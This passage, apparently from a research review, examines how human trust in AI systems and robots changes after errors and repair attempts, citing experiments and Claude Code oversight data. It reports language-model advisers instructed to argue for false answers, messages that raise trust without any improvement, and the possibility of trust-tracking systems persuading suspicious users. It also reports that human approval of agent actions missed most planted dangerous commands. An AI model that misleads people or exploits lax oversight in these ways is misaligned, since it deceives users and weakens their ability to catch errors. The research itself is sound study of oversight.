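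Seeing the model perform also corrected some unrealistic expectations. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had seen its results expected 15 or 16. It got 6 exactly right. People who had seen its results also overestimated its typical miss, which was 4.4 ranks. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own put it at 6.5 ranks, but they put their own typical miss at 8.3. Many participants therefore seem to have chosen not to use a model that they still considered the better forecaster.

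Participants' confidence ratings may explain this. Before seeing the model perform, people were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Afterwards, they were about equally confident in both, and most people with equal confidence chose the human. People seem to have needed clearly more confidence in the model to choose it, and seeing its errors removed that difference.

### Whether people forgive humans more easily

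The paper also claims that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. The studies do not quite test this, because the algorithm and the human made different forecasting errors, and the human's were usually larger. That makes the result more striking, since people who reacted only to the size of the errors should have lost more confidence in the human.

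A bigger difficulty is that the model was usually compared with the participants themselves. People already have an opinion of their own ability, and 15 forecasts may not change it much. Study 4 avoids this problem by using another participant's forecasts. On average across its groups, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it from 3.29 to 2.87 on a five-point scale, while seeing the other person perform lowered confidence in that person from 3.06 to 2.88. Confidence in the model fell more than twice as much, but it had started higher, and people ended up almost equally confident in both.

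Participants also rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that is true, it is a reasonable ground for forgiving a human more readily. The statistical model would have kept making the same kind of error indefinitely. The invoice agent may not learn from its mistake either, but somebody can correct its matching rule, so the manager should find out whether the rule has been corrected before she judges the agent by its old record.

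None of the studies tested the effect of a single error. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, nearly all of which were off by some amount. In Study 1, the model came within five percentiles of the truth less than one time in five. That record is very different from that of an agent that had handled about 1,400 invoices before anyone noticed a mistake.

### How widespread the reluctance is

A much larger body of experiments compares how people respond to an AI and to a human doing the same job. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 such comparisons from 136 studies, covering about 119,000 people. They found a small average preference for the human (standardised difference −0.15, 95% interval −0.22 to −0.08). If the ratings followed bell curves, one person's rating of the AI would be higher than another person's rating of the human about 46% of the time.

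The preference was similar in what people said (−0.12) and what they did (−0.17). Li and colleagues describe the reluctance as decreasing. Results varied widely around the average, with the middle half running from −0.43 to +0.26, and in many experiments people preferred the AI.

These results show that a general dislike of machines is too weak to explain much about what happens after an error. They don't measure the effect of an error itself, because they compare an AI with a human rather than the same AI before and after a mistake. Reliability made no clear difference to acceptance across the studies, but this doesn't show that errors don't matter. The researchers coded reliability only as high or low, and reading that a system is reliable differs from watching it fail.

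The AI's role had a clearer effect. Acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower when the AI carried out an action itself than when it only gave advice. The studies differed in other ways, so the role may not explain the whole difference. Still, the manager might have been less comfortable with an agent that releases payments than with one that prepares them for a clerk to release, even before the agent made a duplicate payment.

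### Mistakes that anyone can spot

Errors of the same size can affect the people who see them very differently. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people were less willing to rely on algorithms after seeing them make such mistakes.

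Two experiments compared blatant mistakes with others that were just as wrong but harder to spot. One used a predictive model in an estimation task, and the other used a language model in a reasoning task. In both, blatant mistakes put participants off the algorithm more. They also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. A third experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to that study's result.

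If people also avoid a person who makes the same mistake, some algorithm aversion is an ordinary reaction to evident incompetence rather than prejudice against machines. Müller-Trede and colleagues have so far presented their work in a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the aversion this explains.

Reacting mainly to obvious mistakes can lead an overseer to keep the worse of two systems. Suppose one invoice agent pays a £4,200 invoice twice, and another applies the wrong tax rate to 40 invoices, losing £150 on each. The second agent's errors cost the company more, £6,000 in total, but only the first agent's mistake is one that anyone in the office would recognise, so a manager who responds to what she notices will replace the first agent and keep the second.

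A blatant mistake can still be a good reason for suspicion. If a manager can recognise only about one in ten of an agent's errors, one recognised error suggests that there may be around ten. The right response is then to look for the others, for example by having someone with more expertise examine a sample of the agent's payments.

Expertise may also make people more forgiving. In the first of the four experiments, participants whose expertise the researchers had boosted were less put off by the algorithm's blatant mistakes, possibly because people who know a subject can also see what a system gets right, while novices can judge it only by its obvious failures. If so, an experienced bookkeeper would react less sharply to the double payment than a director who heard about it in a meeting.

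### A robot that fails and apologises

A robot experiment comes closer to the manager's situation, because its participants saw a distinct success and then a distinct failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 students work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall. In the other, it went to the storage area and reported how many bricks were left.

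In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face on its screen. It then failed, as the researchers had scripted. Finally, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust after each event on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
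| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Participants had given an average trust rating of 65.3 after reading about the robot but before working with it. One failure in the fetching task therefore erased the gain from one success and left trust 8 points below that initial rating. After the apology, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Everyone received the apology, so the experiment can't show whether it caused the recovery. Trust might have partly recovered anyway as the shock wore off.

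Participants soon rated the robot as pleasant and communicative again, but their ratings of its competence only partly recovered. That seems sensible, because they had seen no new evidence that it could do the job.

Naderi and colleagues asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After one failure, 27 of the 30 participants (90%) said yes. After two failures, 19 of the 30 (63%) did. By then the robot had failed at half of its attempts, so refusing was reasonable.

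Willingness to continue fell by 27 points between the first failure and the second, which the trust ratings would not have predicted. The rating after the apology was only about 4 points lower in the counting task than in the fetching task. Participants seem to have had a threshold for stopping that the average rating didn't reveal. The comparison is slightly uncertain, because the researchers say they randomised the order of the tasks but present fetching as the first. Participants were also answering a question about a possible future task, so they lost nothing by saying they would continue.

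### Advisers that are always wrong

In the forecasting and robot experiments, participants always found out about the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments on what can happen when they don't. In these experiments, 934 people took advice on questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. In the first two experiments, people initially answered about half the questions correctly.

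Participants answered 30 questions alone and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser was always right, a mixed one was right half the time, and an unhelpful one was never right.

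In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The researchers measured how often participants switched to the adviser's answer. In some experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they received no feedback.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
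|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: the same, with a human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong when they received feedback, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, the unhelpful adviser's advantage without feedback, 48% against 38%, was well within what chance could produce. That experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so its comparison of the two conditions does not rely on groups tested at different times.

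People without feedback still doubted the adviser at times. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if the adviser was helpful and 53% of the time if the adviser was unhelpful. They often resisted a false claim about something they felt sure of. But on the last question, where they were unsure, they followed both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted their own answer enough to keep it, but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

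Trust and reliance also diverged when participants received feedback. Participants in Experiment 1 rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one. They still followed the unhelpful adviser on 61% of final questions, although it had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants had little confidence in their original answers to these questions. Reliance beyond that level is hard to justify by the adviser's record alone, though people with good experience of other chatbots had some reason to discount four errors.

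Participants also couldn't tell what kind of failure they were seeing. They rated two explanations for the unhelpful adviser's false statements almost equally, giving 5.7 out of 7 to the idea that it had made mistakes and 5.9 to the idea that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Four wrong answers can show that an adviser is unreliable without showing whether it lacks ability or honesty. An overseer needs to know this to choose between correcting the system and restricting it.

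In Experiment 4, people reacted more strongly to a language model's errors than to a human adviser's, but still relied on the model at least as much afterwards. A mixed record, instead of a perfect one, reduced reliance on the model by 35 points and on the human by only 6, which looks like the harsher judgement of machines that Dietvorst and colleagues reported. The model with the mixed record still persuaded 55% of people, compared with 51% for a human with a perfect record.

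The adviser's identity may not have been the cause. The instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Most participants recognised the language model, but 53% of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI. The human advisers also argued less well than the model. Even when given the correct answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. Their poor arguments may have kept them from getting much credit for being right.

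Some conditions in these experiments favoured reliance. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, the questions had little to do with their lives, and nobody could stop using the adviser. The adviser also deliberately argued for false answers in many conversations. However, an ordinary system can defend an unintentional error just as insistently, because it has no indication that its answer is wrong.

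### Why the reactions differ

The table below compares the three kinds of measure. None of the experiments fully tested all three, so any single result is easy to overstate.

| Experiment | Stated trust | Reliance on the next item | Choice to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, Study 1 | About 3.1 out of 5 without seeing the model perform, 2.6 after | Not tested separately | Up to 41 points fewer chose the model |
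| Robot, fetching task | 76.5 after success, 57.0 after failure | Not tested | 90% willing after one failure, 63% after two |
| Advisers with feedback, Experiment 1 | Reliability rated 4.1 out of 7 if helpful, 2.5 if unhelpful | 95% if helpful, 61% if unhelpful | No option to stop |
| Advisers without feedback, Experiment 2 | 4.5 if helpful, 3.9 if unhelpful, not a significant difference | 90% if helpful, 89% if unhelpful | No option to stop |

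Feedback explains the sharpest disagreement among these experiments. Forecasters saw the true result after every prediction, and participants saw the robot fail. The people who kept relying on a consistently wrong adviser as much as before had not been told about its errors. People can recognize a blatant mistake without being told, which may be why it does so much more damage than a hidden one of the same size.

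The invoice manager got feedback on only one payment, and only by luck. If she wants her trust to follow the agent's performance, she needs a regular way to find out whether its payments were correct, such as a monthly comparison with suppliers' statements. These experiments suggest that working with the agent for longer would not be enough.

People also seem to weigh the system against their alternatives. Participants in the forecasting studies always had an alternative that they considered about as good. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the task easier by paying people for any forecast within 20 percentiles, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often. Their confidence in the model did not change. In the adviser experiments, people followed the discredited adviser 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer, and 21% when they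 were sure of it and right. These two figures come from different experiments that showed the same pattern.

An overseer with no good alternative may therefore keep relying on a system she no longer trusts. Her continued use would then be weak evidence of how she judged the error, and she might stop as soon as she had another way to do the work.

How serious the error is probably matters too, although there is little evidence on this. After the robot had failed at both tasks, 77% of participants preferred to use it for fetching in future. Some said that it could correct a wrong delivery on the next trip, and that they could see straight away what had gone wrong. Others preferred counting, because a person can easily check a number. Both groups wanted any errors to be ones they could catch and reverse. But the most anyone could lose in the forecasting studies was a $10 bonus, and the robot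 was carrying foam bricks, so these studies don't show how people respond to a loss of £4,200.

People can also keep following a system despite its record of errors if it argues well. In Experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint presented the adviser's assigned answer as correct whether or not it was. It was fully definite, but it changed far fewer minds than the conversation did. With feedback and a record of errors, 6% followed the hint and 21% followed the adviser who could argue. A confident tone is apparently not enough to keep people relying on a system after it has been wrong, but a fluent explanation may help. However, Jones and colleagues did not separately vary how confident the adviser sounded in conversation.

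The least understood factor is when the error comes. Trust in language models seems to start high, so it has more room to fall than to rise. In Experiment 4, people accepted the model's answer in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, before it had any record. Four correct answers raised this only to 90%, which was not a significant change. An error should lower a person's estimate of a system's reliability less after a long good record than after a short one, but the forecasting studies showed people at most 15 results, the advisers had four conversations to build a record, and the robot had one success before its first failure. Predictions about how people respond to a single error after six weeks of apparently faultless work therefore rest largely on extrapolation.

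## Experiments on repairing trust after an error

Trust repair is anything a system or the people responsible for it say or do after an error to restore warranted trust. The invoice agent could apologise for the double payment or explain it. Its vendor could publish the agent's error rate, show that its record has improved, or let the manager change payments before they go out. Researchers have compared many such methods, but they have usually measured whether trust increased, which is easier than measuring whether the increase was warranted.

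### Apologies and explanations

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user called Alice noticed it. The chatbot apparently got the time zone of a reservation wrong in one conversation, suggested nursing or teaching to Alice in another after she had said she liked solving problems, and cited a paper that didn't exist in the third. Participants then chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correction. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm, such as time wasted on a false reference.

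People's preferences depended on the mistake. For the reservation, they preferred the explanation, then empathy, then the rote apology. For the career advice, they preferred empathy, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, was an excuse. For the invented paper, no preference was statistically significant.

These results show which apologies people like to read. Participants had no option without an apology, and they never had to decide whether to rely on the chatbot's next answer. In the explanatory version of the conversation about the invented paper, the chatbot admits that it produces answers from patterns without checking them, then offers another citation. Alice replies that it sounds right, even though the explanation gave her a good reason to look up the second paper too.

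In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people use a simulated shop's customer-service chatbot, which either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. The chatbot then apologised, asked the customer for help, gave a local explanation (an account of what had influenced that particular answer), offered alternative options, or attempted no repair. People trusted it more after an apology, an explanation or alternative options than after no repair, but asking for help did not increase trust.

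A later journal paper by Konopka and Wiesche tested the same four methods on 261 people, according to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*. Human-like methods, such as apologies, again restored trust about as well as explanations and alternative options, but more people kept using the chatbot after explanations and options. This may be because an alternative option lets a customer finish the task, whereas an apology doesn't. The two papers may share participants, so their similar results on trust shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

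The timing of an admission may matter too. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with guidance from a chat-based assistant. They trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes than when it attempted no repair, and early admissions tended to work better than late ones. An early admission can also leave time to limit the harm, which a trust rating doesn't measure. If the invoice agent had reported the duplicate within the hour, the manager might have been able to stop the payment.

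Explanations also differ in how much an overseer can check. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives the messages that a robot used after delivering something to the wrong room. In one, the robot apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. In another, it said that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. An overseer can check the second message by inspecting the lens and running the delivery again, but has nothing to inspect after the promise.

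Researchers disagree about whether a system should accept the blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which a robot repaired trust best by blaming outside factors for its failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted fault worked better than denials. Neither finding is a good reason to choose an explanation, because the one that restores the most trust may be false. If a developer chose on that basis, the invoice agent might blame the supplier's numbering when its own matching rule was at fault, and the manager would correct the wrong thing.

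### Repeated errors and broken promises

In *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways for a robot to repair trust after repeated errors. According to Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with the robot. After three errors, each followed by an attempt to repair trust, none of these methods had fully restored it.

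Robert suggested that three errors might be the limit beyond which trust can't fully recover, but the experiment doesn't establish this. As *When Robots Say No* points out, the robot kept making errors, so people may not have had time to regain trust before the next one. A robot that has failed three times also deserves less trust than it did at the start, unless something about it has changed.

Esterwood concluded, more practically, that a robot should master the task before it tries to repair trust. Otherwise it may lose people's trust for good, and even if it improves later, they may not give it a chance to show this. Robert added that people might work around the robot, which could reduce their own performance.

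*WSM-Aware HRI* cites studies in which verbal repairs became less effective as errors accumulated and trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than when it had used a simpler repair.

The sharper fall in trust can be reasonable. Suppose the invoice agent errs on 1% of tasks if somebody has fixed it and on 30% if nobody has. After a promise, the manager is 70% sure it was fixed, so she expects errors on about 10% of tasks. If the agent then makes another error, the probability that it was fixed falls to about 7%, and she expects errors on about 28%. Without the promise, she might have been only 30% sure, and the same error would have raised the error rate she expected from about 21% to 30%. Her trust ends up almost the same in both cases, but it falls further after the promise because it started higher.

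### Information about the system

Instead of an apology, the developer could give people information that helps them judge the next answer. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Each participant received confidence scores, an explanation of the system's capabilities, or a way to give feedback and exercise control.

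Trust fell immediately and then recovered in the same way in all three groups, quickly at first and more slowly later. Everyone received one of the methods, so this result doesn't show that the methods were useless. With about 23 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

People's trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of its individual answers. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but slow recovery can be reasonable. An overseer who started with the same opinion as in the earlier calculations, expecting errors on 10% of tasks, would estimate the error rate at 8.3% after two correct answers and 15.4% after the error. She would then need 11 correct answers to return to 8.3%, with each one changing her estimate less than the last. A study with 17 questions after the error can't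 show whether any remaining distrust is permanent.

A message about a software update had a much clearer effect in an experiment reported in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024). The researchers asked 300 people to judge a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals. Some shapes and animals were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, so participants could easily spot a mistake. Others were obscure animals or shapes the researchers had invented.

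The AI identified 80% of the items correctly in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, each participant saw an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice that the underlying model had been updated, or no message. Each group had 30 people for each task. The table shows how much each message changed final trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with no message. The last three rows follow from the differences between groups that Pareek and colleagues report.

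| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology (derived) | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise (derived) | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial (derived) | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% had reduced trust by 0.74 points for shapes and 0.70 for animals. The update notice added about as much trust as this fall had removed, on top of whatever people regained by watching the AI improve. They ended up trusting the AI more than they had before the errors, although it was no more accurate than in the first ten trials.

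Some of the increase could be justified if the notice were true, because an overseer who learns that a developer has replaced a faulty model has good reason to give the old model's errors less weight. But the simulated AI had no model to update, and the notice appeared just before accuracy returned to 80% for everyone. No group saw the notice while the AI continued to fail, so the experiment can't show how quickly people would have recognized a false notice.

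They might not have noticed on unfamiliar items. Participants correctly judged the AI's answers on these items only about half the time, no better than guessing. They were more likely to accept an unfamiliar identification if the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly. The invoice manager would be taking the same risk if she judged the agent's work on foreign tax rules by its record on domestic invoices.

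### Evidence of learning and the power to correct

People seem to dislike an algorithm's mistakes partly because they expect it to repeat them. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) tested this in seven studies with about 2,500 people. In the first two, participants rated algorithms as less able to learn than human experts. They also trusted an algorithm less than a psychologist when both had judged personality correctly 80% of the time.

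In the third study, some participants saw that an algorithm had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year. Others saw only the 80% figure. Seeing the improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 out of 7, about the same as trust in the psychologist. It did not change trust in the psychologist, whom people apparently already expected to learn.

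The record also affected whether people chose the algorithm. In the fourth study, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should judge someone's personality, with a chance of a $1 bonus if they picked the more accurate one. Without any record, 26.7% chose the algorithm. This rose to 50.5% when participants were told it was right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, and to 66.3% when they saw the record of improvement. Disclosing the 20% error rate therefore made the algorithm more popular, probably because participants would otherwise have assumed a higher one.

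The improving record gave people reason to trust the algorithm more. If the figures are cumulative and the algorithm did equal amounts of work each month, it must have been right 90% of the time in the second half of the year to bring the annual figure up to 80%. A reader would then be justified in expecting its next judgement to have a more than 80% chance of being right.

The effect was weaker in the last study, where the share of an algorithm's selected artworks that sold rose from 55% to 60% and then 65%. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for a human curator) to 100 (strong preference for the algorithm), the average rose from 41 to 48, so people still leaned slightly towards the curator.

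In another of the studies, participants could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave the estimate to an algorithm. When the researchers called it an "algorithm", 43.6% of participants chose it, compared with 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm", although participants had learned nothing about its accuracy.

The label "machine learning" can easily mislead an overseer. It describes how developers build a system, and a system built that way, such as the invoice agent, may still repeat a mistake until somebody corrects it. An overseer would have much better evidence of a fix if the corrected agent caught a batch of past duplicates.

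The manager may also be more willing to continue if she can correct the agent's work herself. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A strict limit on adjustments keeps any harm small. If people can move each forecast by at most 2 percentiles, they can add at most 2 percentiles to its error.

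Control can justify more reliance even if it doesn't change trust. In the earlier example in which a correct task gains 10 and an error loses 200, the manager should let the agent continue if it errs on fewer than about 4.8% of tasks. If she can reverse half of the errors without any loss, the average loss per error falls to 100 and the threshold rises to about 9.1%, so she can reasonably keep using a less reliable agent.

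Attempts to reduce algorithm aversion have had a modest effect across many kinds of experiment. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 studies and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If responses followed bell curves, someone who received one of these interventions would be more favourable to an algorithm than someone who didn't about 56% of the time. Changes to the context of the interaction had the largest effect, 0.55, which corresponds to about 65%.

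The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. Knowing how many others found it useful can be informative if those people were able to check the results. Presenting the task as more objective gives an overseer no information about whether the system is accurate or has improved since an error.

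### When more trust is the wrong result

Most of these experiments count more trust, or greater willingness to use the system, as a success. But if the system hasn't improved and people already trust it as much as it deserves, raising their trust makes their judgement worse. A method that raises trust equally for fixed and unfixed systems may be useful to a vendor, but it doesn't help an overseer tell which systems have been fixed.

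Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to compare ordinary and humorous apologies after minor and serious errors by a warehouse robot. They will measure trust, its recovery, people's experience of the interaction and their intention to use the robot again. They expect humorous apologies to restore more trust than ordinary ones after minor errors, but to have a smaller advantage or even do worse after serious ones. If they are right, humour can change how much people trust the robot without giving them any information about how well it works.

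Measuring trust alone has a reasonable defence, because in several experiments the system performed well after its error. Pareek and colleagues' simulated AI returned to 80% accuracy, and the language model in the trivia experiment answered the remaining questions correctly. People who still distrusted these systems may have been too cautious, and a repair that raised their trust could have brought it closer to the right level. To show this, however, researchers would need to compare trust with performance, and ideally include systems that issue the same repair message without improving.

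The invoice example shows the cost of a false message. Suppose the agent will process 1,400 invoices, and without a fix one of them will lead to a £4,200 duplicate payment. The manager normally checks half of the invoices, at £1 each, and a check always catches a duplicate. If she gets a message that the vendor has fixed the agent, she checks only 20%, which saves £420 whether or not the message is true. If it is false, her expected loss from duplicates rises by £1,260, from £2,100 to £3,360. On these figures, she benefits from checking less only if the message is more than about two thirds likely to be true.

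A few of the experiments on repair measured more than stated trust, but none showed that a repair helped people accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones. Konopka and Wiesche measured continued use, which could be a good or bad decision depending on how well the chatbot worked. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people accepted each identification, but compared the repair messages by their effect on trust ratings. Martell and colleagues found that people's trust rose and fell with how reliable they thought each answer was, which suggests that they were paying attention to performance.

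### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason measured appropriate reliance in *Adjust for Trust* (2026, first released in February 2025). Their method changes the help people receive according to how much they currently trust the system, which depends partly on the errors they have seen. It does not use an apology or a notice after an error.

In the experiments, members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

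The researchers looked at cases in which participants had initially disagreed with the AI. Over-reliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants switched to, and under-reliance was the share of its right answers that they rejected. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

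Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give a short argument for its answer whenever a participant's trust was 4 or lower. In those cases, under-reliance fell by 13–31% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10–19%, depending on the task. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20%.

Participants benefited less when they saw the same kind of explanation every time. The doctors' accuracy even fell when they always saw supporting explanations. This could help explain why reading an argument for an answer is often unhelpful. The argument may lead a distrustful person to consider a good answer properly, but it may also give a trusting person another reason to accept a bad one.

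A compulsory ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers showed people a message that the AI was thinking, although it did no extra work during the delay. The message didn't reduce inappropriate reliance or improve people's decisions. Changing how an AI is presented can apparently raise trust, as the update notice did, without helping people decide when to follow its answers.

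In a further test, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1-8B. Half received help that depended on their trust. The table gives the results when trust was low and when it was high.

| Measure | Ordinary help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
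| Both kinds of mistake at low or high trust, as a sum of rates | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy of final decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so people became better at telling the two apart. This gap is 100% minus the sum in the third row.

This is better evidence for an overseer than a higher trust score, but the experiment was small. People also had two advantages that the invoice manager lacks. They learned the correct answer after every problem, and the system could use their regular reports of how much they trusted it. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session instead, their best estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.5 and were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust.

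High trust is also sometimes justified. The more reliable version of the simulated AI was right on only 71% of problems, so a trust rating of 9 was probably a sign of too much trust. The invoice agent, by contrast, has made one known error in about 1,400 payments. If it printed reasons for doubt beside every payment because the manager trusted it, she would probably learn to ignore them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems could compare a user's trust with the system's actual reliability.

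A developer could also misuse a system that tracks trust by detecting when a user becomes suspicious and giving them a persuasive reason to continue. In the main experiments, a language model had written arguments for every possible answer in advance, so the AI could defend a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose such misuse and encourage developers to tell people when an AI system is estimating their trust.

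## Usage records and incident reports from deployed systems

Records of ordinary use cover months of work that people needed done, whereas in the experiments on trust, researchers decided what went wrong and when, and participants had little to lose. The records are harder to interpret than the experiments, because users don't encounter errors at random and the companies that hold most of the records also sell the systems.

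### From approving actions to watching

Some of the largest records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In early 2026, its default settings required users to approve each action. Users could also let it run without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval, and interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares newer and more experienced users' use of full auto-approval and interruptions.

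Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more common as well, rising from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people oversee the agent. A new user checks each action beforehand, so she seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If the invoice manager made the same change, she would no longer release each payment herself. She would watch payments go through the ledger and halt the agent when one looked odd. This works only if she can stop a payment before it leaves the bank. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test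 it before they release it.

The Decoder's press article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the result less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because interruptions rose by about 80% but experienced users still let 91 turns in 100 run to the end.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

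Many corrections also come after the agent has finished. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of about 6,000 coding sessions gathered independently of Anthropic. Users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. In one example, the agent reports a successful fix and the user replies with a screenshot showing the feature still broken.

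The February comparison has a more serious gap, because it loses people who stop using Claude Code. Someone who quit in her twelfth session after the agent deleted a file would not be among the users with 750 sessions.

Suppose that 100 new users run equally many sessions, and that 20 of them always use auto-approval while 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 leave after an error and everyone else stays, the rate of auto-approval doubles from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Trust may well accumulate steadily in many users, as Anthropic suggests, but departures could produce the same curve. Anthropic doesn't list them among the study's limitations.

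The most experienced users also had unusually frequent sessions. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the publication date had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. It uses the results to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action, and such rules would make Claude Code slower to use. This is a good reason to want similar measurements from another organization, though it doesn't make Anthropic's wrong.

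### What approval was catching

Later data suggest that having users approve each action offered little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users accepted 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. A high approval rate is reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran a test in which one request was clearly harmful.

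A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, during each session, replaced one permission request with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, which judges whether an action is destructive or reaches outside the user's systems, blocked the command in 937 cases (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

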